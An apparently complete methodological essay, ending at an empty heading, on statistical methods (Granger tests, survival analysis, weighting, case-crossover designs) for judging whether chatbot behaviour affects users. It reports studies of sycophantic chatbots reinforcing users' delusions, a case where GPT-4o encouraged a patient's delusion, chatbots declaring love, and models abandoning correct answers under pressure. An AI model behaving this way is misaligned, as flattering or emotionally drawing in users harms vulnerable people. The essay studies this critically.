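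Each piece of evidence shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so the user becomes 99 per cent sure of the false claim once twelve more pieces support it than oppose it. This happened within 100 rounds in half of the simulated conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round, but almost never with an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up evidence at random. It affected the user but the user did not affect it, and fewer conversations ended in false certainty than with the sycophantic chatbot. The user could still become certain of the false claim when the sycophantic chatbot was limited to true facts, or when the user knew that it might be sycophantic.

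Chandra and colleagues could establish causation within their model because they controlled how sycophantic the chatbot was and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. Their result shows that a feedback loop could produce delusions in a rational person, but not whether one has done so in any real case.

Sceptics can point out that people with psychosis have long believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages, and that few psychiatrists would say these devices caused the illness. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, place chatbots among these technologies and call "AI psychosis" a contemporary form of familiar psychopathology. They add that chatbots, unlike books and films, converse with the user, which may change the risk.

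Mehta and colleagues also cite *You're Not Crazy*, a case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in support of the sceptical view, though the report's position is more mixed. The patient, a 26-year-old medical professional, had no history of psychosis. She was taking a prescription stimulant and had recently gone 36 hours without sleep when she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot first warned that it could not replace him, but later told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something", and within hours she was in hospital. She relapsed three months later, largely without the chatbot's encouragement, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and again slept badly.

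Pierre and colleagues say the second episode supports the possibility that chatbots are "more coincidental than causal", but they conclude that the chatbot in the first episode clearly helped her delusions to form. So neither of the sceptical papers argues that chatbots make no difference to anyone.

Medical records suggest that the two accounts may fit different people. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* screened the records of 215,712 patients and found 73 relevant cases. Reviewers classed 28 as AI psychosis, 28 as psychosis in which AI featured in the content, and 17 as neutral. They agreed 86 per cent of the time, but they were judging written notes, and nobody observed how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

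### What a hidden topic can do

The chi-squared test rules out the view that a personal baseline and the labels of the user's earlier messages contain everything useful for predicting the user's next message. Few sceptics need to hold that view. They can argue that something unrecorded, such as a sleepless night, drives the user's messages and that the chatbot mirrors them. The chatbot's replies would then carry information about the user's state, picked up from tone and detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. That information would help to predict the user's next message even if the replies had no influence on it, so the chatbot-to-human coefficient would still be positive.

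A topic that persists through a conversation can have the same effect. Suppose one person sends half their messages in conversations about spreadsheets and half in conversations about a theory of the cosmos. In the cosmos conversations, 30 per cent of the user's messages and 50 per cent of the chatbot's endorse a delusion. In the spreadsheet conversations, the figure is 2 per cent for both. Given the topic, every message is an independent draw, so no message influences any other.

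When the user's last three messages were all free of delusion, their next message endorses a delusion 27 per cent of the time if the chatbot's latest message endorsed one, and 6 per cent of the time if it didn't. The chatbot's message has no effect on the user here, but it predicts their next message because it shows which topic they are discussing.

A long enough record of the user's own messages would also reveal the topic, and the chatbot's messages would then add little. But in Mehta's model the influence of the user's messages has a half-life of 2.4 turns, so it can't represent a topic that lasts two hundred turns. The baselines don't solve this either, because each participant has one baseline for all conversations, so the person in the example has the same baseline for spreadsheets and the cosmos. A lasting topic could also inflate the two self-influence pathways, since it makes each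 side's messages resemble its own earlier ones.

The natural check is to give each conversation its own baseline, which would remove the false influence in the example. But a single baseline can't account for topic changes within a conversation, and if the chatbot was first to raise the cosmos, the baseline would absorb that real influence too. Still, if the chatbot-to-human coefficient vanished after this change, there would be little reason to interpret it as an influence.

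### Labels that share their context

The labelling can also link neighbouring messages, because the labeller read each one together with the three before it. Suppose a chatbot writes that a user's theory will rewrite physics, and the user replies "Yes, exactly, go on". The reply looks like agreement with a delusion only when it is read after the chatbot's message. That reading may well be right, but it means the chatbot's words helped determine the labels of both messages.

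When the two sides alternate, two of the three messages before a user's message come from the chatbot. The chatbot-to-human pathway, with a half-life of 0.81 turns, reaches back about that far, so shared context could account for some of that estimate. Shared context is a less likely explanation for the chatbot's influence on itself, which lasts well beyond the one earlier chatbot message in its context. Researchers with access to the text could relabel the users' messages with the chatbot's messages hidden and see how much of the chatbot-to-human pathway remains.

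Labelling errors, even random ones, can also make the chatbot seem more influential than it is. If the labeller misses a user's delusional message but catches the chatbot's enthusiastic answer to it, the answer becomes a proxy for the missing label. The chatbot's answer then helps predict what the user's own history would have predicted if the labels had been accurate.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that temporal dependence is not enough to prove causation and is vulnerable to unobserved confounders. They used it because deliberately drawing people into long delusional episodes would be unethical. They restrict their findings to people with severe experiences who donated their logs, and they did not model what happens when a chatbot refuses or corrects a delusion. They define "influence" as statistical dependence over time, but the abstract omits this definition, so a reader who starts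 there will take the statement that chatbots "exert longer-lasting influence on humans" as a causal one.

A user's message almost certainly affects the chatbot's reply, because the reply is computed from it, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that the chatbot affects the user is weaker because no such mechanism guarantees that effect, and the two accounts disagree about it.

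### Changing the outcome to length

These results don't measure whether delusional messages or declarations of love keep people talking, because the model covers only the messages that users sent. If someone found the chatbot's last message disturbing and left, there is no reply to analyse, so the estimates describe people who stayed.

A Granger causality test is harder to run when the outcome is conversation length instead of delusional content. Each conversation has only one total length, so there are no earlier values to predict it from. An analyst could instead record at each turn whether the user writes again, but within one conversation that record is a run of yeses followed by one no. Everyone who has reached turn 30 has the same 29 yeses, so controlling for the outcome's own past, the step that distinguishes Granger causality from simple correlation, has no effect. The analyst would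 need other signs of how involved the user was before the chatbot said anything romantic, such as how quickly they replied, how much they wrote and how affectionate they had become.

The method is better suited to return visits, because a person's daily use forms a true time series. The analyst could ask whether a declaration of love on Monday predicts more messages on Tuesday than the previous weeks of use would predict. This requires time stamps, which the data released with Mehta's paper omit. It also requires a complete record of each account, because deleting a conversation can make it look as if the user didn't open the chatbot that day. The reverse question, whether heavy use on Monday predicts declarations on Tuesday, has the further problem of missing data, because a chatbot sends no messages on days when nobody opens it. A break-up on Sunday could also explain both the romantic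 conversation on Monday and the long one on Tuesday, even if the user never mentioned it to the chatbot.

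## What does survival analysis solve, and what does it leave open?

Whether a conversation continues after each turn can be recorded as a run of yeses followed by one no. This is too little data for a Granger test but enough for survival analysis. Statisticians developed the method to study how long patients live, but it works for the time until any event that happens once, including the last turn of a conversation.

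Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a conversation ends at this turn, given that it has lasted until now. If T is the number of the last turn:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The hazard can be estimated by counting. If 1,000 conversations begin and 300 end at turn 1, the hazard there is 30 per cent. If 140 of the remaining 700 end at turn 2, the hazard at turn 2 is 20 per cent. The survival curve gives the share of conversations that go on beyond each turn, and multiplying the chances of continuing produces it:

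S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Here S(2) is 0.7 × 0.8, so 56 per cent of conversations continue past turn 2. A curve built from counts this way is called a Kaplan-Meier curve.

Censoring means that the record stops before the event of interest. For example, 60 of the users might export their data just after turn 2, while still mid-conversation. Counting those conversations as finished would raise the hazard at turn 2 from 20 to 29 per cent, and deleting them would discard two turns at which each user is known to have stayed. Survival analysis includes them in the count for turns 1 and 2 and leaves them out from turn 3. This gives the right answer only if they would have continued much like the other conversations that reached turn 3. That assumption may not hold, because heavy users are more likely to be mid-conversation when they export.

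### One row for every turn

To bring in the behaviour, an analyst gives every turn its own row of data. The outcome is 1 if the turn was the last and 0 if the user wrote again. A logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, then takes this form:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + β × B(t) + γ × X(t)

The αₜ terms give each turn number its own baseline, so the regression compares conversations that have reached the same turn. B(t) is 1 if the chatbot's reply at turn t shows the behaviour, and X(t) holds other things known by then, such as the topic and the model version. e^β is an odds ratio. If 10 per cent of users leave after an ordinary reply at turn 20 and the odds ratio is 0.5, then 5.3 per cent leave after a declaration of love. The ratio of those two percentages, 0.53, is the hazard ratio, which is close to the odds ratio whenever the hazard is small.

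Unlike the regression that Moore and colleagues used, survival analysis compares turns by number instead of by the fraction of the conversation completed, and it can directly model declarations that lead someone to end the conversation.

B(t) could instead record whether the behaviour has appeared at all so far, or how many times. Each choice defines a different estimand.

### When has a conversation ended?

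The regression requires knowing each conversation's last turn, but logs do not mark it. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes the public deployment of an assistant whose replies came from human workers. Users often ended a chat by not replying. One stayed silent for 40 minutes and then wrote "Thanks". If half an hour of silence counted as the end of a conversation, that "Thanks" would be a new conversation one message long. Goodbyes are not reliable markers either. A worker asked "Need any food on the way out?" after another user had picked a show to see and thanked the assistant.

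The rule for deciding when a conversation ends can reverse the apparent effect of a message. Suppose a user writes 20 turns on a Monday night, receives a declaration of love in the chatbot's last reply, and adds 15 turns to the same thread on Thursday. If the whole thread counts as one conversation, 15 more turns followed the declaration, but if a day's silence ends a conversation, the declaration came at the end of one. Both descriptions could be fair, since a declaration might make someone stop for the night and also bring them back later in the week. An analyst with time stamps can fit one model for leaving that night and another for returning within seven days.

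Users with open accounts can always add to a thread, so none of their threads is certain to have ended. If a thread is treated as ended after seven days without a message, any thread with a message in the week before the export counts as censored.

### Different kinds of ending

A user may stop because the task is finished, because the chatbot upset them, or because the product has a message limit. Logs seldom show which. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked a chatbot for shopping advice. In 49, the user wrote nothing relevant afterwards, and in the other 18, no user said they had bought anything or given up. The paper rightly does not report this as a purchase rate of zero.

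A conversation's length does not show whether it ended well. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) studied 1,000 conversations from Crisis Text Line, a counselling service that works by text message. Half had ended successfully and half had ended when the person in crisis disengaged. The study paired each successful conversation with an abandoned one of the same length, so length cannot distinguish the two outcomes in that sample.

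Epidemiologists call such rival endings competing risks. Yang, Burgess and Schooling define a competing risk as an event that prevents the outcome or changes its probability (*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, 2025). Analysts usually estimate a separate hazard for each kind of ending, and these add up to the total hazard.

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to analyse each type of ending separately. With a reserved chatbot, 8 per cent of the remaining users finish their task at each turn and 2 per cent leave upset. With an affectionate one, both figures are 5 per cent. The total hazard is 10 per cent per turn for both chatbots, so their conversations average ten turns and the overall hazard ratio is 1. But 20 per cent of conversations with the reserved chatbot end with the user upset, compared with 50 per cent with the affectionate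 one.

When studying users who leave upset, analysts sometimes treat finished tasks as censored records. This does not bias the estimated hazard of leaving upset, but the survival curve built from that hazard describes what would happen if nobody finished a task. For the reserved chatbot, the curve would imply that 33 per cent of users leave upset within 20 turns, when the true figure is 18 per cent.

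A message limit is easier to handle because the user did not choose it. If the limit is a fixed number of messages, the analyst can treat conversations that reach it as censored there. A limit on the amount of text is harder to handle, since a chatbot that writes long affectionate replies will reach it in fewer turns. In both cases, the user may continue in a new window.

### Immortal time

An analysis goes badly wrong if it skips the rows and compares the survival curves of conversations that contain the behaviour with those of conversations that never do. Medical researchers identified the reason in the 1970s.

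Yang and colleagues explain immortal time by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Scientists often wait years between publishing a discovery and receiving the prize, and those who die in the meantime don't win. If a study counts survival from publication, the winners must have lived through the wait, while the other scientists may not have. Epidemiologists call this period of guaranteed survival immortal time, and it makes the prize appear to prolong life even if it has no effect.

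The same thing happens with conversations. In an invented set of logs, each turn has a 10 per cent chance of being the last and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of containing the behaviour, which has no effect on length. The chance that a turn neither ends the conversation nor contains the behaviour is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855, so the first turn to do either is on average turn 6.9 (1 divided by 0.145). Conversations that end before the behaviour appears therefore average 6.9 turns. In the rest, the behaviour also first appears at turn 6.9 on average, but each later turn still has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so nine more turns follow on average and these conversations average 15.9 turns.

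| Comparison | With the behaviour | Without the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, sorted by whether the behaviour ever appears | 15.9 turns | 6.9 turns |
| The same, but counting from the behaviour's first appearance where there is one | 10 turns | 6.9 turns |
| Average number of turns after turn 10, sorted by whether the behaviour appeared in the first ten | 10 turns | 10 turns |
| Chance of ending at any turn, sorted by whether the behaviour has appeared so far | 10% | 10% |

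The second row shows a partial correction that Yang and colleagues warn about. It removes the guaranteed turns from one group, but the other group still consists only of conversations that ended before the behaviour could appear.

In the last row, the behaviour is a time-varying exposure. Every conversation starts in the column without the behaviour and moves to the other column when the behaviour first appears, so the turns before that point count as unexposed. Of 10,000 such conversations, about 3,874 reach turn 10. The behaviour has appeared by then in 1,555 of them, and 155 of those end at turn 10. It has not appeared in the other 2,320, and 232 of those end there. Both hazards are 10 per cent, so the hazard ratio is 1, the correct value.

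The third row also gives the right answer. This method, called a landmark analysis, sorts conversations by what happened before a fixed point, here turn 10, and compares only what comes after. But it leaves out every conversation that ended before then, and if the behaviour affects who stays, the two groups that remain will differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues note that a landmark analysis can still be unbiased when the behaviour has no effect.

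### Involvement is both cause and consequence

The hazard ratio of 1 was correct because the behaviour occurred at random. In real conversations, it depends on the user's mood. A deeply involved user writes warmly, which invites a declaration of love from the chatbot, and is also likely to keep talking. Involvement is therefore a confounder, which we would normally add to the regression, but it may also be a result of an earlier declaration.

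In a hypothetical set of 2,000 conversations that all last at least two turns, the chatbot declares love at turn 1 to half of the users, chosen at random. As a result, 60 per cent of those users are highly involved, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The user's involvement then affects what the chatbot writes at turn 2, when it declares love to 80 per cent of the highly involved users and 20 per cent of the others. After turn 2, 80 per cent of the highly involved users and 40 per cent of the others keep talking, whether or not the chatbot declared love at that turn.

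If everyone received two declarations, 60 per cent of users would be highly involved and 64 per cent would keep talking (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40). If nobody received any, 20 per cent would be highly involved and 48 per cent would keep talking. The true effect of two declarations is therefore 16 percentage points, and all of it comes from the first one.

An analyst who ignores involvement compares the 560 users who received two declarations with the 680 who received none. In the first group 74 per cent keep talking, and in the second 42 per cent do. This 32-point difference is twice the true effect, because involvement also influenced who got the second declaration.

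An analyst who adjusts for involvement finds that 80 per cent of highly involved users keep talking, with or without declarations, and that 40 per cent of other users do so in either case. The estimated effect is therefore zero. The adjustment removes the confounding, but it also removes the effect that the first declaration had through involvement.

Adjusting for involvement can even create an effect where none exists. If lonely people become involved without any encouragement, the highly involved users who received no declaration will be lonelier, on average, than those who received one. The lonelier group will also tend to stay longer, so the declaration will seem to make people leave sooner.

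Errors of this kind can reverse a conclusion. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) describes a hypothetical group of 15,000 patients in which being treated twice lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 66 to 48 per cent. Treatment looks harmful in the unadjusted comparison, where the risk is 51 per cent among patients treated twice and 39 per cent among those never treated. Standard adjustment gives 59 per cent for both groups.

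### Weighting instead of adjusting

Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, proposed a solution for medical studies with the same structure. Their main example was the HIV drug AZT. Doctors decided whether to prescribe it based partly on a patient's count of CD4 cells, a kind of white blood cell. Earlier doses of the drug affected this count, which also predicted survival.

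Their solution uses involvement to calculate a weight for each conversation and then leaves it out of the regression. Conversations in which the chatbot did something surprising, given how involved the user was, count for more. Conversations in which it did the expected thing count for less. Writing Aₖ for what the chatbot did at turn k, and Lₖ for the user's involvement just before, the stabilised weight is a product over turns:

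weight = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | earlier A) / P(Aₖ | earlier A, L up to turn k)

The denominator of each weight is the propensity, the probability that the chatbot would do what it did, given everything measured so far. The numerator is the same probability calculated without conditioning on involvement, and it reduces unnecessary variation in the weights.

In the two-turn example, chance decided who received the first declaration, so turn 1 contributes a factor of 1. Among users who received the first declaration, 56 per cent received the second, so the numerator for turn 2 is 0.56. The denominator is 0.8 for highly involved users, which gives a weight of 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7. For the others, the denominator is 0.2 and the weight is 0.56 / 0.2 = 2.8.

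| Declarations | Involvement | Conversations | Keep talking | Weight | Weighted conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | High | 480 | 80% | 0.7 | 336 |
| Two | Low | 80 | 40% | 2.8 | 224 |
| None | High | 40 | 80% | 3.4 | 136 |
| None | Low | 640 | 40% | 0.85 | 544 |

After weighting, highly involved users account for 60 per cent of the conversations with two declarations (336 of 560), as they would if everyone had received two. They account for 20 per cent of the conversations with none. The weighted share of users who keep talking is 64 per cent with two declarations and 48 per cent with none, which gives the true difference of 16 percentage points.

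The analyst then fits a marginal structural model to the weighted data. For conversation length, this could be a hazard regression in which the chance of leaving depends on the turn number and on how many declarations the chatbot has made so far. The model is "marginal" because it averages over involvement and "structural" because it describes potential outcomes. Shinozaki and Suzuki stress that the model specifies the assumed form of the effect while the weights deal with the confounding, so either can be wrong while the other is right.

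The method assumes no unmeasured confounding, which Fresh and Shin also require for a message effect, and here the assumption must hold at every turn. Robins and colleagues call it untestable. It holds by construction in the example because the analyst can see both levels of involvement. In a log, the analyst must infer involvement from signs such as message length, speed of reply and terms of endearment. The chatbot responds to the full text, and perhaps to a stored memory of earlier chats, so an involvement score can easily miss whatever prompted the declaration. An analyst with access to the model could estimate the propensity for a declaration by sampling the model's reply to the same history many times.

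Robins and colleagues add that the method should not be used where some people are certain to receive the same treatment. For example, workers who are off sick cannot be exposed to a chemical at the factory. Likewise, if declarations of love never occur in conversations about tax, no weight can make up for their absence. Near-certainty is also a problem because it produces enormous weights. Long conversations make this worse because the weights from each turn are multiplied together. If the numerator were 5 per cent larger than the denominator at each of 100 turns, one conversation would count as about 130.

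A separate set of weights can adjust for censoring, which happens when someone's data stop early. But Robins and colleagues assume that nobody who leaves the study comes back, and people often return to old chat threads.

### Who is still talking at turn 50?

Hazard ratios are not easy to interpret, even in a randomised experiment. In a hypothetical trial, half the users are busy and half are lonely, and each is randomly assigned a reserved or an affectionate chatbot. With the reserved chatbot, busy users have a 6 per cent chance of leaving at each turn and lonely users have a 0.6 per cent chance. The affectionate chatbot halves both chances, so the hazard ratio is 0.5 for every user at every turn.

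The hazard ratio for the whole trial is also 0.5 at turn 1, but it rises to 0.92 by turn 50. It rises because the chatbot's affection has kept many busy users in conversation who would otherwise have left, not because the effect of the affection has almost worn off. Busy users make up 21 per cent of those who reach turn 50 with the affectionate chatbot but only 6 per cent with the reserved one, and they are still more likely to leave than lonely users. Randomisation made the two groups alike at the start, but the hazard ratio at turn 50 compares only the users who remain.

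Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* traces the debate to a 2010 commentary by Miguel Hernán, who argued that a treatment harmful throughout could eventually appear protective. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, conclude that the hazard ratio cannot straightforwardly be read as a causal effect. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, defend a causal reading for the population as a whole, in which the ratio shows how the rate of events among survivors would change if everyone received one treatment instead of the other. They do not defend the common reading that it shows how much each individual's hazard changes.

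Bartlett and colleagues also point out that the distortion is small when the event is rare. This helps in a trial where few patients die, but not in a study of conversations, because every conversation ends.

Both groups of authors recommend comparing survival curves, which always include everyone who started. In the trial above, 54 per cent of users are still talking after 50 turns with the affectionate chatbot and 39 per cent with the reserved one. The 15-point difference is a causal effect in the ordinary sense, and it answers the question a regulator or parent would ask. Another option is to compare the average number of turns up to a chosen limit, known as the restricted mean. With logs, which aren't randomised, an analyst can draw the same curves from weighted data, under the same assumptions as before.

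### The behaviour as the event

Survival analysis can also address reverse causation. The event is then the behaviour's first appearance, time is still measured in turns, and the hazard shows whether the behaviour becomes more likely as the conversation goes on. Two studies have modelled chatbot failures this way, though neither covered declarations of love.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) asked nine language models up to 700 exam-style questions each and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. A script then challenged the model up to eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who knew the answer was wrong. The survival analysis treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that had none after eight rounds. The data covered 36,951 turns.

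The risk of failure rose sharply when one challenge differed greatly in meaning from the one before, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The researchers turned one of their models into an alarm and tested it on 140 held-out conversations. In 76 per cent of the 88 conversations that failed, it went off before the first wrong answer, by an average of 2.3 turns. It also went off in 19 per cent of the 52 that did not fail.

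The paper's most surprising claim is that drift in meaning is protective when it accumulates gradually over a conversation, which it attributes to the models adapting. One reason for doubt is that accumulated drift can only grow, so longer conversations have more of it. One of the paper's two methods used a summary of drift for each conversation, and if that summary stopped at the first wrong answer, the apparent protection is immortal time bias again. The other method avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, but the agreement between the two would then be weaker confirmation than the paper suggests. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated drift failed sooner, after a median of 4.2 rounds. Unlike the regressions, that comparison does not hold abrupt changes fixed, but it is still some evidence against a protective effect.

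In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a language model chose between waiting and taking the smaller reward, which ended the run. Of the 84,540 runs across eight models, 14,025 (about one in six) ended early. The researchers fitted the same kind of logistic regression on turns as above, with a baseline for every step.

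They also varied the instructions systematically, so the odds ratios describe the effects of those instructions. Telling the model to act as a child multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by 8.65, compared with acting as an adult, and telling it to act as a senior multiplied them by 5.60. Seeing what other agents did made no detectable difference. The hazard stayed nearly flat over time for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, and peaked both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the methods are likely to stay useful longer than the specific estimates.

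Both studies fixed the maximum length in advance, and no human user could leave. In ordinary logs, users decide which conversations last long enough to show late failures. For example, half of all users might ask about tax, never receive a declaration of love, and leave by turn 10. The other half might write affectionately, stay for 100 turns, and have a 5 per cent chance of a declaration at every turn. The hazard of a first declaration in the logs would then rise from 2.5 per cent at turn 1 to 5 per cent at turn 50 because the tax users had left, even though length had no effect on anyone's chatbot.

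If a script kept both kinds of conversation going, that false increase would disappear, but the hazard of a first declaration would fall to 0.4 per cent by turn 50. By then nearly all the affectionate conversations would have had their first declaration, and the rest would mostly be about tax. The same selection could produce some of the early peaks in the marshmallow runs, because a model playing a child gives in early and the remaining runs have steadier characters. Where a run can continue after the event, the simple remedy is to count every declaration instead of only the first. In the scripted conversations, that rate is 2.5 per cent at every turn, as it should be if length has no effect.

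## Can a conversation or a user serve as their own control?

A user who asks a quick tax question and one who stays for 100 turns differ in ways that no log fully records, so adjusting for the recorded differences may not be enough. Comparing conversations by the same person avoids part of this problem. For example, if someone is equally lonely on Monday and Thursday, a difference in loneliness can't explain why their conversations on those days differed.

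In a regression, the analyst gives each user their own baseline, which economists call a fixed effect. For conversation c of user i, the formula is:

Y(i, c) = α(i) + β × B(i, c) + error

Here B is 1 if the chatbot's first reply declares love, and Y is the number of turns that follow. Subtracting each user's averages from both sides gives:

Y(i, c) − average Y of user i = β × (B(i, c) − average B of user i) + remaining error

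The baseline α(i) is the same in all of the user's conversations, so it cancels. Age, temperament and long-standing loneliness cancel with it, even if nobody measured them, as long as they affect every conversation equally.

Comparing conversations from the same user does not control for things that change between them, such as mood. Suppose one user has ten conversations on bad days and ten on good days. After the chatbot's first reply, she writes 50 further turns on a bad day and 20 on a good day, whatever the chatbot says. She is also more affectionate on bad days, so the chatbot's first reply declares love in six of the bad-day conversations and two of the good-day ones. Conversations with a declaration then average 42.5 further turns, and the others average 30. Her mood accounts for the whole gap.

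A change of topic can do the same, and so can a developing crisis, which may raise both affection and chat time for weeks. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) argue in *These Are Not the Effects You Are Looking for* that data on changes within a person are neither necessary nor sufficient for causal inference. An experiment that compares different people can reveal an average effect without such data.

### A conversation ends only once

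Giving each conversation its own baseline would do little to repair the regression that Moore and colleagues used. The regression would then compare a declaration of love only with other messages in the same conversation. But the number of messages remaining falls by one with every message, whatever anybody writes, so this comparison mostly reflects where in the conversation the declarations occurred.

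If a conversation of 100 messages has declarations at messages 20, 30 and 40, an average of 70 messages follow a declaration and 49 follow any other message, so declarations appear to add 21 messages. If the three declarations came at messages 60, 70 and 80 instead, and the conversation was still 100 messages long, the averages would be 30 and 50, and declarations would appear to remove 20.

Controlling for the message number doesn't help, because within one conversation it determines exactly how many messages remain. The estimated effect of a declaration would therefore be zero in any log. Moore and colleagues' formula uses logarithms and the fraction completed. Adding conversation baselines to it would remove the total length, leaving only the mismatch between their straight line and the true curve to estimate.

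### Several conversations by the same user

Length can serve as the outcome if the analyst compares whole conversations by the same user and counts only the turns after a landmark, such as turn 10. Users whose conversations all contain an early declaration, or all lack one, add no information about the effect, and neither do users who keep a single thread going for months.

A user's earlier conversations also influence later ones. Someone who discovers on Monday that warm messages get warm replies may start Tuesday's conversation warmly. In the largest study of such habits, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed the opening messages of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users of a public site that offered GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Users kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three conversations, but within about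 five conversations they had settled on two to four ways of wording their requests.

Users also tended to reuse their early wording. Zhu and colleagues tracked 13 words and phrases, including "please", "can you" and "help". Users who wrote one of them in their first five conversations later used it 5.7 to 49.4 times as often as users who hadn't. For the letter "b", which they included as a rough baseline, the ratio was 2.2.

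Saying "please" in early conversations might create a habit, or some people might simply be polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving each user an intercept in a regression, and they concluded that individual differences did not fully explain the pattern. The regression can't establish this. Whether someone wrote "please" in their first five conversations never changes afterwards, so a fixed effect for each user would absorb it completely. They used a random intercept instead, which assumes that a user's underlying politeness is unrelated to whether they said "please" early on, but a sceptic would argue that the two are related.

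Users who write "please" early on can go on to use it much more often than other users, even if early use doesn't form a habit. In an invented population of 1,000 users, 100 write "please" in half of their conversations and 900 write it in 1 per cent, and early conversations don't affect later ones. Users who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations will still use it about 29 times as often afterwards as the rest. The real ratio was 11.5. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their logs can't support causal conclusions.

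Their results still suggest leaving each person's first five conversations out of a within-user comparison, which would avoid most of the period when the person's wording is settling. But wording also changes with the task. When people sought social or emotional support, their wording differed from their own usual wording by nearly twice as much as in a random selection of their conversations, a bigger shift than for any other task. So comparing a person's conversation about a break-up with the same person's spreadsheet question would still mix the effect of the chatbot's affection with the effect of the topic.

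### Outcomes that repeat

Comparisons inside one conversation work better with an outcome that can occur many times, such as how quickly the user answers each reply, measured from time stamps, or how much they write. If a user usually answers after 40 seconds but takes 15 after a declaration of love, the declaration may have drawn them in. They may also have answered faster because the message was shorter and quicker to read, so the analyst has to account for the length of the chatbot's message.

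Both measures are missing when the user leaves, so an average of the observed delays covers only people who stayed. The analyst can include the departure as a censored reply delay.

Goodbyes bear more directly on whether harmful behaviour lengthens conversations. Suppose a user types goodnight eight times over several months. The chatbot answers four of these goodbyes with a declaration of love, and the user writes again within ten minutes after three of them. It answers the other four with a plain farewell, and the user writes again after one. Eight goodbyes are far too few for a conclusion, but making the same comparison within each of hundreds of users would remove stable differences between them. The estimand is the chance of writing again after a goodbye, which is narrower than conversation length.

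### The turn before the user left

Maclure introduced the case-crossover design in 1991 to study sudden events. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* (Shahn, Hernán and Robins, 2022) illustrates it with a study of exercise and heart attacks. In the paper's simplified version, researchers ask patients whether they exercised in the hour before the attack and whether they did so in the same hour a day earlier. The original study estimated that the risk of a heart attack was 5.9 times as high in the hour after vigorous activity.

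For chatbots, the event is the user's departure. The analyst takes the last turn of each conversation, checks whether the chatbot's reply contained the behaviour, and does the same for a control turn, say ten turns earlier. In 1,000 invented conversations, 900 have the behaviour at neither turn and 10 have it at both. These 910 drop out, because they show no difference between the two moments. Of the others, 30 have the behaviour only at the exit turn and 60 only at the control turn:

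odds ratio = 30 / 60 = 0.5

If the design's assumptions hold, the odds that a user leaves are half as high after a reply with the behaviour as after one without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.78. Stable loneliness can't explain the result, because it was the same ten turns earlier. The topic can't explain it either, unless it changed during those ten turns.

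People often announce that they are leaving. If a chatbot tends to answer "goodnight" with "I love you", declarations of love will cluster at the exit turn because the user has already decided to go. The odds ratio for leaving could then exceed 1 even if the declarations delay some departures. One solution is to use control turns where the same user said goodbye but stayed, though this excludes people who never say goodbye.

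### When the behaviour becomes more common

The exit turn always comes after the control turn, so a behaviour that becomes more common as conversations go on will appear more often at the exit. Suppose the behaviour has no effect on whether people leave, and occurs independently in 4 per cent of replies at the control turn and 6 per cent at the exit turn. The expected odds ratio is (0.06 × 0.96) / (0.04 × 0.94), or about 1.5, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the behaviour drives people away. If the behaviour kept people talking, the same trend would hide part of that effect.

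Medical researchers can sometimes balance a trend by adding control periods after the event, but a conversation has no turns after the exit. They can also use a case-time-control design, which measures the trend in people who did not have the event and divides it out (reviewed in Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Core Concepts*). To apply this to a conversation that ended at turn 40, the analyst finds another that continued past turn 40 and compares turns 30 and 40 in both.

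| Conversations | Behaviour only at the later turn | Behaviour only at the earlier turn | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at the later turn | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Continued past it | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Corrected for the trend | | | 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.40 |

The correction assumes that the trend would have been the same in both groups if the behaviour had no effect. Bots and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail in medicine because people who are about to fall ill may already be taking more drugs. In a conversation, people who are about to leave may write short, practical messages that make the chatbot less likely to declare love. If this halved the odds of a declaration at the exit turn, the odds ratio would be 0.5 even if declarations had no effect on leaving, and the corrected ratio of 0.4 would be further from the true value of 1.

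*Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*, a systematic review, found three case-crossover studies that reported a trend in exposure but did not adjust for it.

### Effects that last and behaviour that persists

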